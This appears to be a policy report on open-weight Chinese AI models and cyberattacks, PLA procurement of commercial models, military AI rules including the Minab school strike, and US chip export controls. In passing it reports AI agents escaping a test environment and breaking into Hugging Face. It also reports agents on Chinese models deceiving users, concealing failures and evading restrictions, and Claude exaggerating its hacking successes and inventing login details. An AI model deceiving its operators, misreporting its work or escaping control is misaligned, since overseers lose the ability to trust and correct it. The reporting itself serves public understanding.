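Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do, though they accepted that defenders can benefit too. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had warned on 17 August that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Like Anthropic, OpenAI loses business to free models. According to an Axios report cited by Lawfare, a source close to the Trump administration said that the leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months.

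Some people who share the worry want a different remedy. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe describes how criminal groups could manage teams of hacking agents on their own machines, where no AI company could see them. He proposes spreading the same tools quickly among defenders.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, is among those who think the alarm is exaggerated. He and others pointed out that a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly traced a serious attack to it. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, Lambert argued in an earlier essay, written after Anthropic announced Mythos, that critics of open weights wrongly treat the gap between open and closed models as fixed and wrongly assume that anyone who downloads the weights can get the same results as a company with plenty of computing power and well-made tools. Joint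 British and American tests of Kimi K3 in July gave this view some support, since the model never achieved the most serious kind of exploit.

A month without a known attack is fairly weak evidence, because people who run a model privately leave no records with its developer and investigations take time. CrowdStrike soon found signs of GLM-5.3 in the files of the South Korean bank attacker. That person relied mainly on DeepSeek, however, so the case does not show that GLM-5.3 made the attack possible.

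Lambert is right that hardware and skill matter, but they are a smaller obstacle for an organised gang than for a lone amateur. A gang can rent servers, and ready-made agents such as ARTEX supply much of the tooling.

The best example of open weights helping defenders comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with hosted frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the malicious commands and code it needed to submit. It then used GLM-5.2 on the same material. The company noted that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy" (quoted in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, argues in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that the incident reversed the frontier laboratories' favoured account, in which open models are the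 danger and closed models provide the defence.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web reports that Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI called this overstated. Unlike most hospitals and small banks, Hugging Face employs skilled engineers who could set up a large model in an emergency.

Closed providers could also meet some of this need by giving verified defenders a version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic does this through Project Glasswing, whose members used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. But an organisation responding to a break-in cannot wait for approval. Z.ai also argues that small security teams and volunteer projects should not depend on a few companies for permission.

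The value of restricting a model like Mythos therefore depends on how defenders use the time before an open model catches up. In this case, they had between four and five months. Once defenders find a flaw, somebody has to write a fix and every user has to install it. A few months will often be too short for software that people rarely update, such as the controls of old industrial machines.

### Removing dangerous material from training

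Moonshot tried a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026. The company removed cyberattack material from the training data to make the model less able to hack. On one hacking test, its score fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the tasks, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. An attacker who can make several attempts may hardly notice the difference.

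In principle, filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data should protect an open model for longer than training it to refuse, because someone who wants the missing skill has to teach it to the model. The best-known evidence comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted later attempts to teach them the subject for up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of text, though they could still use dangerous information if a user put it in the prompt.

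Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology. A model that is good at programming knows most of what it takes to write an exploit, and much of GLM-5.3's skill came from practice on tasks rather than from documents. A thorough filter might also make the model worse at legitimate security work. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, less than two weeks after announcing the model, so other people can now test how easily the lost skill can be restored.

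### Safety policies and reports

American developers publish more about their safety work than Chinese ones. A typical frontier safety policy lists dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and sets out what the company will do if a model acquires them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, counted twelve companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025. METR's list at the end of that year also had twelve companies, none of them Chinese.

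Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. It was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which set that deadline, in Seoul in May 2024. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed domestic commitments covering safety testing and transparency later in 2024.

The grades in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index show a less simple division between the two countries. In December 2025 the institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had a panel of experts grade eight developers:

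| Developer | Country | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | C |
| xAI | United States | D |
| Meta | United States | D |
| Z.ai | China | D |
| DeepSeek | China | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− |

No Chinese company did well on the index, but xAI and Meta did no better than Z.ai or DeepSeek. The index relies heavily on what companies publish, which favours those that routinely write long safety documents in English. It may miss tests that a Chinese company shows only to its regulator. The panel also did its work before California's law on safety frameworks took effect.

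The leading American companies usually publish a system card with a major model, describing tests for dangerous abilities and deceptive behaviour, but GLM-5.3's card is almost entirely about performance. DeepSeek has sometimes published more. Its paper on the R1 model, which appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, included a safety evaluation. DeepSeek judged the model's own safety to be moderate, about level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and much higher when the model was combined with the company's external risk controls, which do not come with the weights.

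Outside evidence on how Chinese models behave is growing. In September 2026 Reuters identified at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents built on Chinese models deceived users, concealed failures or tried to get round restrictions. Reuters found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped its operators' control, as agents at American companies had. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told Reuters that China's AI industry needed more safety testing and stronger checks and balances, and that he expected the leading laboratories to make corrections.

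## Military use and the rules armed forces set for it

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), can download Qwen, DeepSeek or Kimi as easily as a private company can, and run them on networks with no outside connection. Public documents show that PLA units want these models for jobs ranging from translation to cyberattacks, but there is much less evidence that any unit relies on one in operations.

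### What the PLA has tried to buy

PLA doctrine treats information as the decisive element of modern war, and PLA planners want AI to speed up decisions and make strikes more precise. China's state-owned defence groups have struggled to develop the technology, so the PLA also looks to civilian companies under a policy called military-civil fusion. The PLA advertises many of its needs in public tenders.

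Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) systematically studied these tenders in *China's Military AI Wish List*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They used keyword searches and a language model to identify more than 9,000 AI-related tenders from January 2023 to December 2024. They translated the documents with a language model, then read a large subset themselves, referring back to the Chinese text.

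Many of the tenders targeted American strengths. The PLA repeatedly asked for tools to detect ships and submarines and to counter US space systems. It also wanted software that predicts unrest from news and social media, systems that make and detect deepfakes, and a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Systems that advise commanders have a special appeal because the PLA's leaders doubt their officers' judgement.

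Most of the budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months away, which suggests the tenders were for experiments and prototypes. None was for a major weapons system. The total of 9,000 also covers far more than language models, including virtual reality, data management and factory robots. Probasco and colleagues stress that a tender does not show whether anyone delivered a working product or whether the PLA adopted it. Other researchers cannot easily check the findings, because the tenders are no longer online and CSET withheld references to individual documents.

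Contract awards are somewhat better evidence, since they show that a supplier won the work. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years. It identifies 1,560 winners, of which only 338 won more than once. Among these repeat winners, companies outside the traditional defence industry won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions, according to CSET. But eleven of the fifteen biggest winners were state-owned companies or institutions with defence ties.

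### Tenders that name commercial models

The CSET samples end in December 2024, just before DeepSeek's R1 model made the company famous. Later tenders often name a commercial model. The examples below come from IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), which covers the records in the House committees' November report, and from McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

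| Date | Purpose | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Use on a military office network | GLM |
| March 2025 | Cyber range, a training ground for hacking and defence | DeepSeek |
| May 2025 | Research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling, with 16 Nvidia H100 chips | DeepSeek, Qwen |
| August 2025 | Translation, document writing, flight path analysis | DeepSeek |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | DeepSeek, Qwen |
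| May 2026 | Writing software and building agents on an isolated network | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax |
| 2 July 2026 | Medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
| 10 July 2026 | Cyber range | DeepSeek |

Both cyber range notices include requests for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", so they may belong to a single project. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

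Tenders that name DeepSeek are a tiny share of what the PLA buys. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of them over six months of 2025, on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. BusinessWorld reported in October 2025 that Reuters had seen a dozen tenders naming DeepSeek and only one naming Qwen, and could not verify all the notices Jamestown counted. By 2026 Qwen appeared regularly in tenders, so the PLA does not seem committed to one supplier.

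McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA is already "deploying" commercial models, which goes further than their evidence. They acknowledge that procurement documents do not support comprehensive claims about adoption, as their February report with Probasco had said. The Pentagon was more cautious in its December 2025 annual report on China's military, which said that military-civil fusion gave the PLA "an opportunity" to use private breakthroughs, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025).

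### Military papers and early use

Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents by Chinese military researchers, including over 60 that Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation had analysed, and found widespread use of distillation. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a paper from PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. The unit's researchers used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise sensitive military source code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could summarise code inside military networks. At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to create training data for a tool that monitors social media.

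Neither American model was at the frontier when the papers appeared. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and Haiku was the smallest model in its family. The papers show that an old or cheap American model can still be useful for a narrow military task. Cheung sees a more ambitious aim, to copy the reasoning steps of Western models into smaller systems that the PLA controls. China rejects the American accusations of distillation and says US companies have done much the same.

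Some military papers are overconfident. According to the Jamestown Foundation, one group claims that DeepSeek is about one-eighth the size of GPT-4 and can therefore run on drones. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size. Researchers at an army artillery academy reportedly consider DeepSeek's R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles and recommend the "more compact" V3. The full versions of R1 and V3 have the same number of parameters, so either the researchers or the summary of their work must be wrong.

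Other PLA writers are more sceptical. They report that V3 sometimes gives unstable or risky tactical advice, such as over-aggressive target assignments, and that the tests were small, which reduces confidence in the results. They also worry about data leaks and about officers relying on reasoning they cannot inspect.

The clearest case of actual use is in engineering. A senior designer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek in aeronautical research. A 2024 paper described shrinking an image-processing model so that drones could analyse video without a radio link, and researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated naval operations. These two projects are closer to combat than aircraft design is, but they don't prove that the PLA has fielded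 either system.

The PLA may not need the world's best model for most of this work. Probasco and colleagues point out that America's lead in developing frontier models does not guarantee that its forces will adopt AI faster. In December 2025 the Pentagon tried to speed up adoption by opening GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models to millions of its staff, beginning with Google's Gemini.

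### Zhipu and the Cyberspace Force

In an annex to their November report, the House committees alleged that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force had visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, now called Z.ai, several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees understand the bureau to be responsible for signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed, IANS reported.

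Visits could mean anything from a sales meeting to joint work on hacking tools. The PLA can run GLM without working with Zhipu directly, since the weights are public. It might need direct contact to get a model before release, or to have Zhipu's engineers adapt it for military tasks. The last reported visit took place the month Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, its strongest hacking model, but no public evidence connects the two.

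Seyfferth (2026), summarising a Bloomberg investigation, also writes that four of Zhipu's founders earlier worked on an AI project partly funded by an institute that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, considers close to Chinese intelligence. This funding is weaker evidence than a contract, and it does not show what Zhipu does today.

The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 for aiding China's military modernisation. Zhipu said the listing had no factual basis. That June, an unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, but did not publish the evidence. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support intelligence work, so a company may have little say in whether it helps.

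### State hackers and American models

Evidence of operational use is stronger in hacking, largely because American AI companies can see how customers use their models. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft reported closing accounts linked to state hackers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The hackers mostly used the models for research, translation, coding help and phishing messages, and OpenAI judged that the models gave them little that other tools didn't already offer.

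The models were doing much more of the work by the autumn of 2025. Anthropic reported that a group it judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. It estimated that the AI had carried out 80–90% of the campaign, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. Claude also exaggerated its successes and sometimes made up login details, so the operators had to check its results.

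These reports probably overstate the share of state hacking that relies on American models, because the use of downloaded weights is much harder to detect. Outside investigators have to find traces on the attacker's or victim's machines, as CrowdStrike did with the second ARTEX campaign.

Chinese officials also worry about American models. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He did not say anyone had used them against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

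### Russia, Iran and North Korea

Russia has the most battlefield experience of the three, but its known AI weapons use small image-recognition systems rather than frontier models. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence said Russia's V2U attack drone could find and select targets by itself using an Nvidia computing module. This account comes from Russia's enemy, though Ukraine had examined captured drones.

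Russian hackers do use larger models. In July 2025 Ukraine's cyber emergency team reported malware that sent requests to Qwen, a Chinese model, on the servers of Hugging Face, an American company, and ran the commands the model returned. The team linked the malware with moderate confidence to APT28, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence.

Recorded Future found that public evidence on Iran is mostly about hackers using Gemini and ChatGPT. Iranian officials have also said that some of their missiles use AI, but this could refer to route-planning software, which may not involve a language model.

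In March 2025, North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, watched tests of attack drones that state media said were equipped with AI. Outsiders could not confirm what the software did. North Korea's use of AI to earn money is better documented. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that North Korean operatives were using Claude to get and keep remote technical jobs at American companies, a scheme that US officials say helps fund North Korea's weapons programmes.

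### What governments have promised

The main American rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Such weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most of them before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or specify how much judgment is appropriate.

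China supports a ban in principle, but on a very narrow category. In a 2022 paper for UN talks in Geneva, it gave "unacceptable" autonomous weapons five features:

- they carry enough force to kill
- no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task
- nobody can stop them once they have started
- they kill and maim regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets
- they learn from their surroundings and develop in ways that exceed human expectations

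If a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable under China's position, hardly any military would want to build one that qualifies. A drone swarm that picks its own targets would be acceptable as long as an operator could call it back. The PLA's tender for controlling more than 80 aircraft is therefore compatible with that position. In 2018, Chinese diplomats also said they wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons but not their development.

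Russia opposes new binding rules on autonomous weapons. It argues that existing humanitarian law is enough and that each state should decide how to keep control of such weapons. It has made no promise that would stop it from fielding a drone like the V2U. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on further talks about autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it.

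On military AI, the United States and China have come closest to agreement over nuclear weapons. After Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, each government published a statement saying that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. The statements are not a treaty and do not provide for inspections. They also leave room for AI in early warning and intelligence analysis, so a president could still make the final decision based on a false alarm from an AI system. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review went further, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out such a decision.

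### Maven and the Minab school

The US war with Iran in 2026 tested the American promise of human judgement. US forces used the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images with other intelligence to help officers choose targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, although many teams worked in parallel and planners had probably chosen some of the targets before the war.

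One American strike hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

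Accounts differ on how much Maven contributed. Bloomberg reported that the system had recommended the school site as a target. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a French summary of Bloomberg's reporting, blames Palantir's AI in its headline, but its text lists faulty intelligence, outdated images and excessive reliance on Maven as contributing causes. It puts the number of children killed at 123. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

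Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. David Petraeus, a retired US general who was not speaking for the investigation, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

Even if Petraeus is right, the human decision may have added little protection. An officer with no time or reason to look for a newer image can repeat the system's mistake by approving a recommendation based on an old one. Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer called this sort of failure a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

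Directive 3000.09 does little about this problem. Maven recommends targets and people order the strikes, so Maven is a decision-support system, which the directive does not define as an autonomous weapon. The strike could have followed the directive's review rules and still killed more than a hundred children. The PLA's tenders suggest it wants many similar systems, and China's definition of unacceptable weapons would not cover them either.

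### Why outsiders cannot check

No international body has the right to inspect military AI. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties, including China and Russia, to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. Each state conducts its own review and does not have to publish it. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

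An inspector may also be unable to tell by looking at a drone whether it waits for an operator's approval before striking, and a software update can change whether it does. To see how much control people have, the inspector would need the code, the operators' instructions and the records of strikes. Armed forces guard all of these closely because an enemy could use them to deceive the system.

Civilian AI laws usually exclude military use. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, partly because the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states. The Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence. China's Interim Measures do not apply to a model that a PLA unit runs on an internal network. The American state laws regulate developers and give state officials no power to inspect the Pentagon.

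Developers can set their own conditions on military use, but these have also been weak. In 2024 researchers linked to the PLA published a paper on ChatBIT, a military question-answering tool based on Meta's Llama, whose licence prohibited military use at the time. DeepSeek's original licence for V3 also banned military use "in any way", but the company released R1 in January 2025 and an updated V3 that March under the MIT licence, which has no such ban.

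## US export controls on chips and rented computing

Advanced chips are much harder to copy than model weights. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them using American software and machinery. Because of those connections, US law requires licences for chips that may never enter the United States. Since November 2026, the rules have also covered some of the computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

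### How US law reaches a chip in Malaysia

The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It covers exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers to a new user or use within a foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues licences and writes the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

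Suppose TSMC makes an Nvidia chip in Taiwan and a distributor ships it to a data centre in Malaysia. BIS can require a licence only if the chip is "subject to the EAR". American goods are subject to the EAR wherever they are, and so are foreign goods that contain enough controlled American parts. A Taiwanese chip may contain no American parts, so BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule. The rule covers goods that a foreign factory makes directly from certain US technology or software, or with major equipment that came from such technology. Nearly every advanced chip qualifies, because the leading chipmakers use American design software and production tools.

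Being subject to the EAR does not by itself mean that a chip needs a licence. That depends on its performance and on four other things:

- the destination, such as China
- the headquarters of the recipient or its ultimate parent, so that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese
- the end use, such as a supercomputer or a weapon
- the end user, if the recipient is on the Entity List

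The Entity List can cover goods that the other tests do not. Z.ai is on the list, so it generally needs a licence to receive anything subject to the EAR, including chips too slow to fall under the AI limits. In September 2025 BIS extended the list to companies at least 50% owned by listed ones. This "Affiliates Rule" lasted about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it for a year, following a trade truce with China. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, a listed company's separately incorporated subsidiary is not automatically covered.

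BIS can also act without publishing a rule. It can tell one company in an "is-informed" letter that a particular product needs a licence. Nvidia received such a letter about its H20 chip in April 2025.

An applicant's chances of getting a licence depend on the review policy. BIS normally refuses applications under a presumption of denial, but under case-by-case review it weighs each one and may approve or refuse it. A change of review policy can therefore open or close a market while the licence requirement stays the same.

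### How the limits changed from 2022 to 2025

BIS measures a chip's arithmetic speed by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. It is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, but multiplying that speed by 16 gives almost the same TPP. The calculation leaves out sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the speeds in many advertisements.

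The first controls, issued in October 2022, covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 and a chip-to-chip data rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Developers train large models on thousands of connected chips, so BIS hoped to limit clusters as well as individual chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but could do as much arithmetic as the chips they replaced. *Where the Chips Fall*, a study of the Biden-era controls by the think tank CSIS, identifies such products as one of the controls' three main weaknesses, along with smuggling and overreliance on fixed technical criteria.

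In October 2023 BIS dropped the link speed criterion and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. This made it harder to avoid the limit by dividing a large processor into several small ones. The same package introduced the headquarters test and, as Mondaq reported, added 13 organisations to the Entity List. Blank Rome's *Breaking down the Latest National Security Tech Regulations* notes that the 2022 and 2023 rules also bar US persons from supporting the development or production of certain chips in some countries.

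Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,370, just below a limit of 2,400. But it could read its memory at 4,000 GB/s, faster than the H100. When a model generates text, the chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, so a chip with modest processing power can still run a trained model well. The H20 letter of April 2025 restricted sales for only a few months before the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip again.

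The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept adding to the rules at the end of the Biden administration. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended American jurisdiction over foreign-made chipmaking equipment. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued in January, requires manufacturers such as TSMC to presume that an advanced chip designed by a foreign customer is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise, for instance because a trusted company designed it or because it has too few transistors.

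The same week, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the most ambitious measure, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and covered some model weights. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* describes the rule's three groups of countries. BIS would have presumed approval for 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, and denial for Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in Group D:5. Every other country would have had an allocation of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes an exception for small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP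 a year per recipient, or about 1,700 H100s.

Poland and Switzerland were among the countries with an allocation. Foreign governments and American chip companies objected. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. But the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies were unsure which older requirements still applied.

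### Selling chips to China

The current policy on chip sales to China dates from 15 January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The figures below come from the manufacturers' published specifications.

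| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | About 15,800 | 3,350 GB/s | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | 4,800 GB/s | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | About 36,000 | About 8,000 GB/s | No |

The H200 is well within the limits. The B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, exceeds the TPP limit by about 70% and the memory bandwidth limit by more than 20%. BIS seems to have set the TPP limit with AMD's MI325X in mind, since the chip is less than 1% below the limit and the rule names it as an example. The memory bandwidth limit also makes it harder to repeat the H20 strategy of combining slow arithmetic with very fast memory.

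A chip below both limits still needs a licence, and the exporter must meet many conditions. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Exports must not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. The buyer must have security measures and must screen its own customers to keep military users and listed companies from reaching the chips over a network. The exporter must also give BIS a list of any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A buyer that rents out the chips needs BIS's approval to pass on model weights trained on them to anyone not named in the licence application.

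The total TPP of a given chip exported to China and Macau is also capped at 50% of the total shipped to American customers since the chip's launch. If Nvidia had sold 1 million H200s in the United States, for example, it could export up to 500,000 to China and Macau. It could not export any chips of a model it had never sold in the United States.

Before each shipment is exported, an independent American laboratory must test a sample of it in the United States. Most of these chips come from Taiwan, so they must first pass through the United States, where the government can collect a 25% tariff that President Trump announced that week. A chip sent directly from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial.

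BIS expected the change to add about 100 licence applications a year. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* objects that selling H200s to China gives its developers high-end chips they would not otherwise have, which helps them build better frontier models. It also expects ambiguity and enforcement problems. The conditions give BIS information it would not get from an ordinary sale, but they depend on reports from a buyer in China, where BIS cannot inspect without Chinese consent. Chips are also hard to recover once they are there.

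### Chinese companies in other countries

A Chinese company cannot use the January policy for a data centre in Malaysia. The rule keeps a presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, even for an H200, so the company could have a better chance of getting the chip for a data centre in Hangzhou than for one in Johor.

In November 2023, BIS introduced a licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule later moved this requirement to a different section of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, some exporters questioned whether the requirement still applied, as Holland & Knight (2026) explained.

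BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, the guidance confirmed that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company receives them. Holland & Knight adds that the requirement also covers servers and other products that contain the chips.

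Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports that the guidance did not require genuine operators of existing data centres to stop using or servicing their equipment if their activities otherwise complied with the EAR. BIS said this would apply "until further notice".

The guidance covered companies that receive chips. A Chinese developer could avoid the requirement by renting time on chips held by, say, a Malaysian company.

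### The rule on rented computing

BIS issued an advisory opinion in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS saw no export because the customer received the results of calculations but no hardware, software or controlled technology.

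The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed that freedom on 19 November. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because a recent executive order changed the official term. It is an interim final rule, so it is already in force while BIS takes comments.

BIS controls the chips according to what the data centre will do with them, rather than simply declaring rental to be an export. A supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if the supplier knows the centre will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. Indirect access also counts, so a Malaysian operator cannot avoid the rule by renting its chips to a Singaporean company that sublets them to a Chinese developer. BIS will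 review applications case by case.

The threshold for a significant volume is 12,000,000 TPP. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS has also removed the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content. Putting an American chip into a foreign-made server therefore does not avoid the rule.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the data centre does. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sent there may end up in China. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. American-headquartered companies do not need this licence for their own data centres there if the supplier files reports. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to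 AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

The rule also restored older licence requirements for countries in Groups D:1 and D:4, which include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, which still covers every destination. BIS can therefore apply the new data-centre test to a Taiwanese chip anywhere outside the United States.

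BIS has also tightened checks on chip factories by reducing the ways they can show that an advanced chip is harmless when its designer comes from a country subject to licence requirements. Without this change, a Chinese developer might order its own AI processor from a foreign factory through a design company in, for example, Singapore.

### What 12,000,000 TPP can do

At about 15,800 TPP each, the threshold works out as:

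12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips of the H100 class

The number is the same for the H200, because its arithmetic is no faster. It takes only about 333 B200s to reach the threshold, which would fill fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

The computing power of 760 H100s is small for a company that wants to train a frontier model. At 40% of their top speed with 16-bit numbers, the chips would do about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. At that rate, training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 15 months, and a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, would take more than ten years.

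A company that only wants to run a finished model can do much more with 760 chips. A server with eight H200s can hold Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at 8 bits per weight. A Chinese company could run about 95 such servers without reaching the threshold, and each could serve many users at once.

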